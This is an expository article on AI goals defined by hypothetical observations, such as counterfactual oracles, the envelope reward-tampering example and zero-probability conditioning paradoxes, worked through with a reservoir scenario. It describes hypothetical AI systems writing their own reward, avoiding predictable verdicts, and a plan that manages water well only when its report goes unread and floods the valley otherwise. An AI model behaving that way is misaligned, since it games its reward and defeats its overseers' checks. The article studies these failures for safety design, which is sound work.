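# Goals defined by hypothetical or counterfactual observations: what conditioning on rare and impossible events means

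## Goals that refer to observations nobody has made

Designers usually give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a quantity to maximize, such as points in a game, a company's profit, or the rating that a person types in. Some AI safety researchers have proposed goals in which the quantity depends on an observation that nobody has made and probably nobody ever will. For example, a system's goal might depend on the verdict a supervisor would give if a message had been lost, even though messages are almost never lost. The event that such a goal supposes has happened is called its *conditioning event*, written E, and the goal is called a *conditional goal*. To pursue it, the system needs a rule for working out what would follow from E. Several such rules exist, and they agree in easy cases but give different answers when the probability of E is tiny or exactly zero.

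### Why use a hypothetical at all

The direct alternative is to write down what is good and have the system maximize that, but the description would be long. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, holds that an AI built to do right things without looking any further at humans would need a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) containing a large amount of data. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an online encyclopedia entry, says that the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake would not fit into one page of computer code. The entry concedes that nobody can be certain of this without first settling what values are.

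Smaller cases illustrate much the same point. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a trading system that buys any asset whose price it expects to be higher tomorrow. The rule doesn't cover cases where somebody might freeze the asset, or where the purchase might be illegal or indecent. The worry also arises outside thought experiments. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document the company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation".

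A designer can instead point to something that already contains the answer, typically a person's considered judgment. This approach, called indirect normativity, specifies values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) works out one such goal in full, and the later proposal QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") takes the same general approach.

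A designer might define a goal by a hypothetical judgment, even when real people are available to ask, because a system that learns its goal from people's answers while already pursuing that goal can gain by influencing the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change the contents, but an agent told to maximize whatever the envelope will hold in an hour can write its own reward. The proposed fix is to have the agent maximize the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still change what is in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held.

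Armstrong and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a child on a grid of twelve squares can collect money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, and visiting a parent settles which career is right. In one version both parents would answer "doctor", but the ordinary learner never asked. Without an answer it counted each career as half right, so it walked to the money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1. A second learner, whose goal was the answer the mother *would* give if the child went and asked her, walked to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The simulation shows that a learner can gain by avoiding a verdict it could already predict, and that defining the goal by the hypothetical answer removes that gain. It does not show that hypothetical verdicts are wise, because the researchers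 took the mother's hypothetical answer as the correct standard for both learners.

Goals of this kind can also save human time. In the scheme that Christiano describes, a system about to act flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. On heads, it consults a human. On tails, it predicts what the human would have told it on heads and uses that prediction. One person can then oversee many decisions, and can take hours over a judgment even when the system has only a second to act.

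### The general form

These proposals share a shape. The system should choose the action a that maximizes

E[V | E; a]

where the E in front of the square bracket means "expected value", the average over possibilities weighted by their probabilities, and the E inside is the conditioning event. V is the number that matters, such as a reviewer's verdict. The vertical bar means "supposing that". The semicolon keeps the action apart from the event: the system does not discover a, it tries out each candidate in turn and compares the results. One more ingredient does not appear in the notation at all, namely the probability distribution over which the average runs, which is the system's picture of the world before it supposes anything.

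Most of the difficulty lies in the conditioning bar and the unstated distribution. In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. He then asks what the expected utility of an action means when nobody has specified the distribution or how to interpret the action as a supposition. He proposes to leave both to the AI by having the idealized reflection judge actions directly, but grants that a successful AI will have to reason about such quantities anyway. Delegation therefore lets the designer avoid a philosophical commitment, but the AI still needs some rule for reasoning from suppositions.

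Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show how to get a conditional goal out of an ordinary reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system whose answer, on rare occasions, no human ever reads. On those occasions (the event E) an automatic process later compares the answer with what happened and pays a reward S. On all others the reward is zero. The expected reward for an answer a is then

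P(E) × E[S | E; a]

and as long as the answer has no effect on P(E), that factor is a constant, so whichever answer maximizes the product also maximizes the conditional expectation. With a suitable scoring rule the best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the safety benefit to a missing causal path: the state of the actual world no longer feeds into the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing it.

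Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company heading for 6 ended up at 7.8 if the network published a 6. The network was trained only on the unread forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. The design is meant to produce this result, but the result is also its drawback. *Contest*, a call for useful questions to put to such oracles, describes the answer as "about another world, that we don't inhabit". Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, accepts the same gap for actions. The agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs that action in the real one.

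### A report lost in transit

Suppose a system runs a reservoir. At dawn, before anyone can tell what the weather will do, it plans whether to hold the water back or release some that day. Later it sends a report on the plan through a radio relay to a reviewer, who scores the plan from 0 to 100. The designers worry that the system will learn to write flattering reports. However, the relay occasionally drops a report, and the reviewer then scores the plan from the raw records (gauge readings, valve logs). So the designers define the goal as the score the reviewer would give from the raw records had the relay dropped the report. We will call this the *dropped-report example*.

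One day in a hundred is stormy. The relay loses 1 report in 10,000 on calm days and 1 in 100 during storms, regardless of the plan or the report's wording. The designers are following the advice in Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) to build the hypothetical on a random event that the AI cannot manipulate. From the raw records, the reviewer would score holding the water at 90 on a calm day and 20 in a storm, and releasing it at 60 on a calm day and 80 in a storm.

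Which plan is better depends on what "had the relay dropped the report" means, and ordinary English allows at least three readings. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that an oracle's safety depends on the exact counterfactual used.

One way to suppose the loss is to have the system *learn* of it, for example from a trustworthy colleague who says that the relay will drop today's report. Losses are much more common in storms, so the system should now consider a storm much more likely than it did at dawn.

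One can also imagine rerunning the day until the relay drops the report, throwing away every run in which the message gets through. In a million runs, about 10,000 are stormy, and the relay loses 100 reports in those and 99 in the 990,000 calm runs. Of the 199 runs left, about half are stormy, which matches what the system would conclude if it learned of the loss. The match depends on when each run starts, though. These figures assume a start at dawn. If each run instead starts when the report is sent, on a day that has turned out calm, none of the surviving runs are stormy.

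Or we can suppose that somebody *forces* the loss, say by pulling the relay's plug at the right moment. Pulling the plug isn't evidence of bad weather, so the chance of a storm stays at 1 in 100. Philosophers and statisticians have precise versions of this idea, including intervention, written do(E), and considering the closest possible world in which E is true.

### The probability behind the example

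An *event* is anything that either happens or does not, such as a storm or a lost report. Its *prior* probability is the one it has before anybody learns or supposes anything more, which for the storm is 0.01. To find the probability of an event A given E, the usual rule takes the share of E's probability in which A also happens:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states this ratio formula on the condition that P(E) is greater than zero. For the reservoir, the probability of both a storm and a loss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The probability of a loss with or without a storm is 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000199. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of a storm given a loss, which is about 0.503.

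With that number, the ranking of the two plans reverses. If the system supposes that it has learned of the loss, the expected verdict is about 55 for holding the water and about 70 for releasing it. If it supposes instead that someone forced the loss, the probability of the storm stays at its prior of 0.01, and the expected verdict is 89.3 for holding and 60.2 for releasing. The records, the reviewer and the relay are the same in both calculations.

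All of this works because a loss, though rare, has a positive probability. A more specific goal might suppose a loss at exactly three seconds into a ten-second transmission. If a loss, when it occurs, is equally likely at any point in the ten seconds, its timing has a *density* of 0.1 per second. Multiplying the density by a length of time gives the probability that the loss falls within that interval, which is 0.05 for half a second and 0.0001 for a thousandth of a second. An exact instant has no length, so its probability is zero. Yet every loss occurs at some instant, so an event with probability zero can still happen. Possible events with probability zero are called *measure-zero events*, and any quantity with a density produces them, because each of its exact values has probability zero.

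A density is not a probability. It changes with the units (0.1 per second is 0.0001 per millisecond), and it can exceed 1. If the transmission were confined to a twentieth of a second, the density would be 20 per second.

The probability of a loss at exactly three seconds is zero, and so is the probability of a storm together with a loss at that instant. The ratio formula therefore gives 0/0, which is undefined because any number multiplied by zero gives zero. Yet a reasonable answer seems to exist. If the weather has no bearing on *when* in the transmission a loss occurs, the chance of a storm should stay at about a half.

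Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, concludes that the ratio formula is not even an adequate analysis of conditional probability, and proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, including genuine possibilities with probability zero. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, explains that many authors take the formula as a definition, while others take conditional probability as the basic notion and the formula as at best a fact about it. A designer could avoid the zero by rounding to the nearest millisecond, but the event that the goal supposes would then have a prior of about 2 in 100 million, and very small priors cause problems of their own.

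### Scoring a plan and searching for the best one

An *optimizer* is any process that searches over actions or outputs for the one with the highest score. Examples include a chess program that compares moves and a training procedure that keeps whatever behavior received the most reward. Conditional goals are goals for optimizers, so their definitions have to meet a higher standard.

Suppose the reviewer's method misjudges only one possible plan in a million, but gives each of those bad plans a higher score than any sound one. Someone who draws up a single plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad plan that the reviewer scores highly. If they score many random plans and keep the best, the risk rises with the number of plans, even though the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. The risk is about 0.1% with a thousand plans, 63% with a million, and above 99.99% with ten million.

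*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* develops this argument for people inspecting possible futures. Whatever criteria the inspectors use, a future is far more complicated than the criteria, and an unlimited search will turn up "marketing worlds", which rank at the top because everything in them serves to impress an inspector. Adding more checks does not help, because the search then finds worlds that pass those checks too. Searching less may help. The essay suggests picking at random among futures that seem acceptable, or choosing only among the roughly 33 million that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, provided that none of those decisions gives control to another optimizer aiming at the same criteria. The argument has no measurements behind it, and nobody knows how common marketing worlds are, but it requires only that they exist and outscore the good ones.

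A conditional goal can be exploited in a way that an ordinary goal can't. The ratio formula divides by P(E), so only the 199 days in a million on which the relay loses the report affect a plan's score. This hardly matters for the plans a human engineer would think of, because they treat the reservoir the same way whether or not a radio message gets through. But a wide enough search will also cover plans that first check the relay, then manage the water well if the report is lost and flood the valley if it arrives. Such a plan can earn a perfect score under the designers' definition.

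## Events of probability zero: the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox and disintegration

The ratio formula gives 0/0 for a loss at exactly three seconds, even though an answer of about a half seems right. Other events of probability zero are harder to handle, because two calculations that both seem right give different answers. The best-known case is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrei Kolmogorov, which concerns a random point on a globe.

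### A point on a great circle

Suppose a point lands at random on a sphere, so that regions of equal area are equally likely to contain it. We then learn that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, the half-circle that runs from pole to pole through Greenwich. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

One approach uses the symmetry of the sphere. Every meridian is half of a *great circle*, a circle that cuts the sphere into equal halves. The equator is also a great circle, so we could turn the sphere until the Greenwich meridian lay where part of the equator used to be. A point on the equator seems equally likely to be at any longitude, so a point on our meridian should be equally likely to be anywhere along it. The meridian covers 180 degrees, and 60 of those are within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/3.

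The other approach leaves the sphere where it is. A belt of latitudes near the equator has more area than an equally wide belt near a pole, and the latitude φ of a random point therefore has density (1/2)cos φ, where φ runs from −π/2 at the South Pole to π/2 at the North Pole. Latitude and longitude are independent, so learning the longitude should leave this density alone. The probability of a latitude within 30 degrees of the equator is then

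1/2 × (sin 30° − sin(−30°)) = 1/2

Neither calculation contains a mistake, but they use different thin regions around the meridian and let them shrink. A strip of constant width has as much area near the poles as near the equator, which gives 1/3. A wedge between two neighboring meridians is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, which gives 1/2. Both regions shrink to the same half-circle, and knowing that the point lies on it gives no reason to prefer one region over the other.

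The same problem arises without a curved surface. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, takes a number X chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and supposes that it is either 1/4 or 3/4. The chance that it is 1/4 seems obviously to be 1/2. But we could equally well describe X by its square root, which has density 2y at the value y and is now either 1/2 or about 0.87. The larger root has the higher density, so weighting the roots by density lowers the chance that X is 1/4 to about 0.37. Anyone who uses densities this way has to say which description they are using.

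### The same ambiguity in a goal

Two rain gauges stand in separate valleys above the reservoir. Each gives a reading between 0 (dry) and 1 (full). We will assume that the readings, X and Y, are independent and uniform. The designers decide to judge plans by the verdict the reviewer would give if the two gauges agreed exactly, perhaps because they take a matching pair as a sign that both gauges work. If the reviewer would score releasing water at 100 times X, and holding it at 60 whatever the readings, then the choice of plan depends on

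E[X | the gauges agree exactly]

and releasing is better if this mean is above 0.6.

Exact agreement means that the difference D = X − Y is zero. For any fixed reading x of the first gauge, a small interval of D corresponds to an equally long interval of Y, so the joint density of X and D is 1 wherever both readings are on the scale. Given D = 0, X is therefore uniform from 0 to 1, and its mean is 1/2. Releasing scores 50, and the system holds the water.

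Exact agreement also means that the ratio R = Y/X is 1. For a fixed x, an interval of values of R now corresponds to an interval of Y that is x times as long, so the joint density of X and R is x instead of 1. When R = 1, the density of X is proportional to x. Scaling it to have a total of 1 turns it into 2x, and the mean is

∫ x · 2x dx = 2/3

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Releasing scores about 67, and the system releases the water. (The ratio is undefined if X is 0, but that has probability zero and makes no difference to the calculation.)

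Bungert and Wacker (2020) give a starker version in *The lion in the attic*. Two independent quantities follow the standard bell curve, and we learn that they add up to zero, or equivalently that their ratio is −1. If we condition on the sum, the first quantity's density is highest at zero, but if we condition on the ratio, its density there is zero.

Nothing limits us to two answers. Suppose we count the gauges as agreeing when

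|X − Y| < ε · w(X)

where ε is a small number and the window function w sets how much disagreement we tolerate at each reading. If the first gauge reads x, then Y has to fall within ε·w(x) of x on either side, which has probability 2ε·w(x), except very close to the ends of the scale. As ε shrinks to zero, the factor 2ε cancels, and the density of X becomes proportional to w(x). A constant w gives the answer based on the difference. Setting w(x) = x gives the answer based on the ratio, because the ratio is within ε of 1 exactly when the difference is smaller than ε·X.

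The window w(x) = xᵏ gives a mean of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which rises from 1/2 toward 1 as k grows from zero. The window w(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ gives a mean of 1/(k + 2), which falls from 1/2 toward 0. For k = 8, the two means are 0.9 and 0.1. We can therefore get any mean strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable window, and so could an optimizer that controlled w. Bungert and Wacker make the general point that almost any probability distribution can serve as the conditional one.

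If the designers ask for approximate agreement instead, the event has positive probability and the ratio formula gives an indisputable answer, but they still have to decide which event they mean. If they accept readings within 0.01 of each other, the event has a probability of about 0.02 and the mean of X is exactly 0.5. If they accept readings within 1% of each other, the event has a probability of about 0.01 and the mean is about 0.665. A programmer who writes a tolerance into code makes the same decision, possibly without noticing.

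### Kolmogorov's definition

Kolmogorov's response, in 1933, was to stop asking about a single event on its own. We first choose a quantity T that the event is about, such as the difference between the gauges. We then look for a function H that supplies an answer H(t) for every value t that T might take. These answers have to average out correctly. For every set B of possible values,

E[1_B(T) · H(T)] = E[1_B(T) · X]

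where 1_B(T) is 1 if T falls in B and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, if we collect all the cases in which T falls in B, the average of the answers must equal the true average of X.

For the difference D, the function H(d) = (1 + d)/2 meets this condition. When X exceeds Y by d, X lies between d and 1, and the midpoint of that range is (1 + d)/2. When Y is larger, d is negative and X lies between 0 and 1 + d, which has the same midpoint. For the ratio R, one function that meets the condition equals 2/3 when r ≤ 1 and 2/(3r) when r > 1.

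Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, describe a problem with this definition, which determines H only up to exceptions with total probability zero. A full conditional distribution requires one such function for each event, and each function can have its own exceptions. Because there are usually uncountably many events, the combined exceptions could leave no value of T at which the functions' values form a probability distribution.

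Chang and Pollard recommend disintegrations, which use whole distributions from the start. Their definition also covers measures with an infinite total, but for probabilities it amounts to this:

1. Take a probability distribution P over outcomes (here, pairs of readings) and a quantity T that each outcome determines.
2. For each value t, choose a distribution P_t that puts all of its probability on outcomes where T = t. Exceptions are allowed only for a set of values with total probability zero.
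3. Make sure that for every non-negative quantity f, such as a reviewer's score, its average under P_t varies with t in a way that permits integration (the technical term is *measurable*).
4. Check that mixing the distributions P_t together, in proportion to how likely each t is, gives back the original P.

With μ for the distribution of T, and E_t for an average taken under P_t, the last condition reads

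E[f] = ∫ E_t[f] μ(dt)

This is familiar arithmetic when T has only two values, such as whether the relay loses the report in the dropped-report example. The chance of a storm given a loss times the chance of a loss, plus the chance of a storm given a delivery times the chance of a delivery, equals the original 1 in 100 chance of a storm.

We can picture each pair of gauge readings as a point in a square. Disintegrating by the difference divides the square into lines parallel to the diagonal, and disintegrating by the ratio divides it into lines that fan out from the corner where both readings are zero. The diagonal, where the gauges agree, belongs to both sets. Nearby parallel lines stay the same distance from it, but nearby lines in the fan get farther from it as the readings increase, so conditioning on the ratio gives more weight to high readings.

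### Unique almost everywhere

Chang and Pollard state a theorem that, under mild conditions, a disintegration exists and is essentially unique. For a probability distribution, it is enough that the outcomes form a complete, separable metric space (as the possible values of any finite list of real-valued measurements do) and that the events about T include each single value of T and are generated by a countable collection of sets. Any two disintegrations by the same T agree for all events at once, except at a set of values of T that has total probability zero.

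This degree of uniqueness is enough for most statistical work. If a statistician intends to apply the conditional distributions to whatever value is observed, the probability of observing an exceptional value is zero. Da Costa, Pförtner and Cockayne (2025), in *Constructive Disintegration and Conditional Modes*, treat disintegration as the formal meaning of conditioning in Bayesian statistics.

A conditional goal, however, specifies in advance the value to condition on. In the disintegration of the gauge readings by D, we can replace only the distribution for D = 0 with one that makes both gauges read 0.9 for certain. The new distribution still puts all of its probability on outcomes where the gauges agree. Mixing still gives back P, because the altered distribution has weight zero in the mixture. So the altered family is also a disintegration, and it makes the mean of X given exact agreement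 0.9. The theorem therefore determines the answer for almost every value of D but leaves it completely open for D = 0, the only value the designers asked about.

The usual way to close this gap is to require continuity, meaning that the answer at a value should be the limit of the answers at nearby values. For D, the formula (1 + d)/2 approaches 1/2 as d approaches zero, so continuity excludes 0.9. For R, the answers approach 2/3 from both sides of 1. Continuity thus gives one answer for each variable but no reason to choose the difference over the ratio. Myrvold finds the same on the sphere, where continuity leads to the cosine density if we slice by meridians and to the uniform density if we slice by circles parallel to the Greenwich circle.

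### Conditioning relative to a variable

Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is "inadmissible". On this view, "given that the gauges agree exactly" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a variable, as "given that the difference, among all the values it could have had, is zero" does. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) defends ordinary statistical practice on the grounds that Bayes' rule conditions on a variable taking a value, and the variable supplies the small intervals that shrink toward that value. An arbitrary event of probability zero has no natural choice of intervals.

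As an awkward consequence, the probability depends on how we describe the condition. The physicist E. T. Jaynes accepted something close to this and held that the term "great circle" is ambiguous until we specify the limiting operation that produces it. Myrvold thinks this is confused, because many sequences of regions shrink to the same circle and the circle does not depend on which one we choose. The probability does depend on that choice, but if it is really the probability given that circle, Myrvold sees no reason why it should change with the description.

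Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications*, defends Kolmogorov by comparing the paradox to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's famous cases. Someone can rationally believe that the morning star is bright tonight while doubting that the evening star is, even though both are Venus, because they think of the planet in two ways. Rescorla argues that how an agent represents an event can also rationally affect the agent's conditional probabilities. This may well be right about agents' beliefs, but for a designer it means that two specifications that pick out exactly the same possible worlds can lead the system to do opposite things, as the difference and the ratio did with the reservoir.

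Another defense is that the two answers concern different questions and so never conflict. Each is correct relative to its own set of alternatives, and the feeling that only the uniform answer is right for a great circle comes from geometry and has no basis in probability theory. One attempt to carry this out assigns probability 1 to the supposed event and then uses Kolmogorov's conditional expectation to extend that assignment to all other events. Wacker objects that the extension is not well defined. For a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the conditional expectation can have any value at the point 0, since that point has prior probability zero. Once we assign probability 1 to that point, the extension depends entirely on this arbitrary value. The objection shows that naming the alternatives is insufficient without a rule (such as continuity) for choosing among the permitted answers,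 though it does not refute the claim that conditioning is relative.

Easwaran, whom Myrvold quotes, concludes that conditional probability takes three inputs: the event whose probability we want, the event we suppose, and the partition, meaning the full set of alternatives to which the supposed event belongs. An experiment or the context would normally supply the partition. Myrvold replies that real experiments never need this machinery, because an instrument can distinguish, and a lab notebook can record, only finitely many outcomes.

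### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi took conditional probability as primitive, specifying it directly subject to axioms instead of defining it from unconditional probabilities. Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent conditional probability also allows conditions with probability zero. In 2003, Hájek, whose criticism of the ratio formula came up earlier, argued for taking conditional probability as primitive. This view is attractive because a probability conditional on the gauges agreeing exactly can be definite without reference to any variable or limit.

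The central axiom in Rényi's system, as Myrvold presents it, links one condition to another:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

This axiom constrains the answers even when C has probability zero. Suppose C is exact agreement and B is a reading above 1/2. Someone who assigns X a uniform density given C must set the mean of X given both B and C to 3/4. Someone who assigns it the density 2x must set that mean to 7/9. Both satisfy the axiom, as does anyone who starts from a different window. The axioms determine only whether a set of answers is consistent, so the designers must supply the answers themselves. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, make the same complaint about the approach that descends from de Finetti, which describes the admissible answers without selecting one.

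On the sphere, symmetry can select answers for some events of probability zero. Myrvold constructs a system of conditional probabilities that covers every circle and the parts of it that have positive length. The system stays the same however we rotate the sphere, and it gives a uniform distribution on each of these sets. But symmetry conflicts with countable additivity if we also condition on sets such as the points on the equator whose longitude is a rational number. Symmetry requires each of these points to have the same probability, and since there are infinitely many, that probability must be zero. The points can be arranged in a list, so countable additivity makes the probability of the whole set the sum of the probabilities on the list, which is zero instead of one. To condition on such sets, we have to give up either symmetry or countable additivity.

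Myrvold's other example comes from the philosopher Cian Dorr. A fair coin lands once a day, throughout an infinite past and an infinite future. Let "past" be the proposition that it landed heads on every earlier day, and "future" the proposition that it will land heads on every later day. Both have probability zero. The tosses are independent, so the chance of heads today given "past" should be 1/2. But today is not a special day, so moving everything forward by one day should not change any conditional probability either. That move turns "past" into "past, and heads today", and it turns "future, and heads today" into "future". If we take the relative probabilities of these propositions to be positive, it follows that

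P(heads | future) = 1 / P(heads | past)

and since neither probability can be greater than 1, both must equal 1. Dorr accepts this result and gives up independence. Myrvold would rather leave these probabilities undefined, which preserves both independence and the symmetry between days.

Statisticians lose very little by leaving a probability undefined, and Myrvold shows how to do Bayesian inference, describe random processes and relate beliefs to objective chances using only conditions with positive probability. An undefined probability would be a much bigger problem for a system with a conditional goal, which would have nothing to maximize. Myrvold does accept zero-probability conditions where the set-up singles out one variable. For example, suppose a ball lands at a random distance x from the left edge of a table one unit wide. We can safely say that a second random ball has probability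 x of landing to the left of the first, because nobody would think to describe the first ball's position in a way that changes this probability.

### Asking how anyone would find out

According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of Kolmogorov's 1933 book, Borel insisted that we not only choose a variable but also explain how somebody would carry out the measurement on which we condition. The explanation must be realistic enough to divide the possibilities into events with positive probability, which the zero-probability event approximates. The history credits Kolmogorov with a philosophical advance in making the choice of partition explicit, but suggests that Borel's stricter demand is needed to rule out nonsense. Kolmogorov's formal definition permits partitions so strange that an event has probability zero even given that it happened.

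Several modern proposals add geometry for a similar purpose. Bungert and Wacker define a standard answer for any smooth curve or surface by weighting its points according to the original density and the ordinary length or area. This corresponds to surrounding the set with a tube of constant width, and it gives 1/2 for the gauges. They reserve this method for cases where the condition is just a set of points. If an instrument measured the ratio and displayed 1, they would condition on the ratio instead, which gives 2/3.

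Trésor and Lukashchuk ask the modeler to state a *metric*, a rule for the distance between any two outcomes, together with the prior probabilities. They then condition on the outcome being within a small distance of the event and take the limit as that distance shrinks to zero. On the globe, distances along the Earth's surface give a probability of 1/3 for the 30-degree question, and distances on a flat map whose axes are latitude and longitude give 1/2. The modeler must still choose a metric, as they acknowledge, but the choice becomes a claim that data can sometimes test.

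They tested it with a simulation in which an object points in a random direction. One instrument accepted a trial only if the object's compass angle was extremely close to a chosen value, and a noisy sensor measured the object's full orientation. In one version, the accepting instrument measured closeness by the angle in space, and in the other by the difference between numerical readings. Two analysts, one using each metric, then calculated a range meant to contain the object's tilt 90% of the time. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, only the analyst whose metric matched the instrument's got the right coverage, though the two analysts agreed when the sensor noise was small and disagreed more as it increased.

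A test on the magnetism of ancient rocks, where nobody knows the right metric, gave less clear results. Models with a curved geometry predicted held-out measurements slightly better than a flat one at 7 of 11 sites, which is weak evidence for any particular geometry. The simulation is good evidence that the correct answer depends on how someone detects the condition, since both analysts had the same prior and data.

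This is a problem for a goal that supposes an observation nobody will make, because there may be no instrument to consult and no record of past cases to score the candidates against. The designers can still describe an instrument in the supposition. "A device subtracts one reading from the other and displays 0.00" is a better conditioning event than "the gauges agree exactly", because it has a positive probability and leaves less to interpretation.

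### When no program can compute the answer

A conditional probability can be fully specified and still be impossible for any program to compute. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct two random quantities between 0 and 1 whose joint distribution is *computable*, which means roughly that a program can draw samples from it to any desired accuracy. Yet no program can compute the distribution of one quantity given the other. The construction encodes the halting problem (the question of which computer programs eventually stop) in the conditional distribution, so a program that computed this distribution could also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in general.

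Part of the difficulty is again continuity. A program that works from approximations can only compute continuous functions, and Ackerman and colleagues give a simple example whose conditional distribution is discontinuous everywhere, whichever version we choose. Requiring continuity doesn't solve the problem, because in a smoothed form of their main construction, the conditional distribution has a version that is continuous everywhere, and still no program can compute it. So no procedure can compute the conditional distribution for every computable model of the world and every conditioning variable, even with unlimited time.

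The result concerns the worst case. The two-gauge example has simple densities, and a short program can handle it. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable for quantities with discrete values and for models with a computable conditional density, under suitable technical assumptions. Conditioning on a noisy measurement is also computable if the error is added to the quantity, is independent of everything else in the model, and has a bounded, computable density. This holds even when conditioning on the exact quantity is not computable. The theorem shows only that a program exists, and the program may be very slow.

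The designers could therefore suppose that a slightly noisy device compares the gauges and reports a match. That would guarantee a computable answer, but the answer would depend on how the device compares them. If it subtracts one reading from the other, adds a small bell-curve error and displays zero, the mean of X is 1/2. If it divides one reading by the other, adds the same kind of error and displays one, the mean is close to 2/3, and the system opens the valves.

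## What an "observe" statement means in a probabilistic program

Anyone who builds a system with a conditional goal eventually has to write the goal as code, and the code has to do something definite when it reaches the condition. Languages for this already exist. A *probabilistic program* is an ordinary program that can also draw random values and can contain an *observe statement*, an instruction that conditions the program on a piece of data. For the dropped-report example, five lines are enough:

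```
storm = flip(0.01)
if storm: lost = flip(0.01)
else:     lost = flip(0.0001)
observe(lost)
return verdict(plan, storm)
```

flip(p) returns true with probability p, and verdict looks up the score the reviewer would give the plan from the raw records in that weather. The first three lines are the system's model of the world, the fourth contains the conditioning event, and the last returns V, the number to maximize. The system should pick the plan with the highest average output, which depends on how the language handles the fourth line.

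### Running the program until the condition holds

The simplest rule is to run the program from the top and check the condition at the observe statement. If the condition is false, we discard the run and start again. The output is the average over the runs we keep. This is the *rejection semantics*, which Jacobs (2021) takes as the intuitive meaning of an observe statement in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*. For the reservoir, this rule gives the same answer as learning of the loss, so the system releases the water.

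Some languages use "observe" differently. In *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025), an observe statement reads a value, updates the program's beliefs and continues whatever the value is. The average then includes every possible value, weighted by its probability. If the fourth line worked this way, the system would check whether the relay had lost the report and include both cases in the average. The chance of a storm would stay at 1 in 100, and the same five lines would make the system hold the water.

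Rejection can be expensive. Let p be the probability that a run survives, and N the average number of runs needed for one survivor. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves us where we started, so

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. The reservoir program needs about 5,025 runs per survivor, and half a million runs leave only about 100 survivors to average, few enough for luck to affect a comparison between plans.

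If p is zero, the program never returns. For example, a program that requires a loss at exactly three seconds into the transmission rejects every run with probability 1. We can fix this by accepting losses within a tolerance band. A band of a hundredth of a second on either side of the three-second mark contains 0.2% of all losses, and it takes about 2.5 million runs to get one accepted run. Halving the band's width doubles that number. The shape of the band also matters, because a band on the difference and a band on the ratio can give different answers however narrow they are, as with the two gauges.

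This extra computation comes from the method, and other methods can reach the same average. In *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015), Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues study a small language whose programs can flip coins, branch and loop. They prove that one can replace the observe statements in any such program with a loop that reruns the program until every condition holds. For example, suppose we flip a biased coin twice and observe that the results differ. The first result is then a fair coin flip, because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely. The translated program keeps flipping pairs until it gets two different results.

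They also prove that one can remove the conditions without restarts by changing the probabilities of the coins. In the reservoir program, the storm coin would get a probability of 0.503, and the loss would become certain. The new program has the same average output and wastes no runs, but writing it requires first calculating how likely each branch is to pass its observations. Jansen and colleagues warn that such calculations are often infeasible for programs with loops.

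### Programs that hang and conditions that never hold

Rejection semantics leaves open how to treat runs that never finish. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, a program tosses a fair coin and, on one outcome, hangs forever. On the other, it tosses two more coins and observes that at least one of them is heads. The problem is to find the probability that the last coin was heads.

Half of all runs hang, 3/8 finish and pass the observation, and 1/8 fail it. The last coin is heads in 1/4 of all runs. If we count only the runs that finish and pass, the answer is (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3. The probabilistic language R2 uses this convention. But a run that hangs never violates an observation, so we could also include it in the total, which gives (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7. Jansen and colleagues use this second rule because it agrees with the standard treatment of hanging in programs without observe statements.

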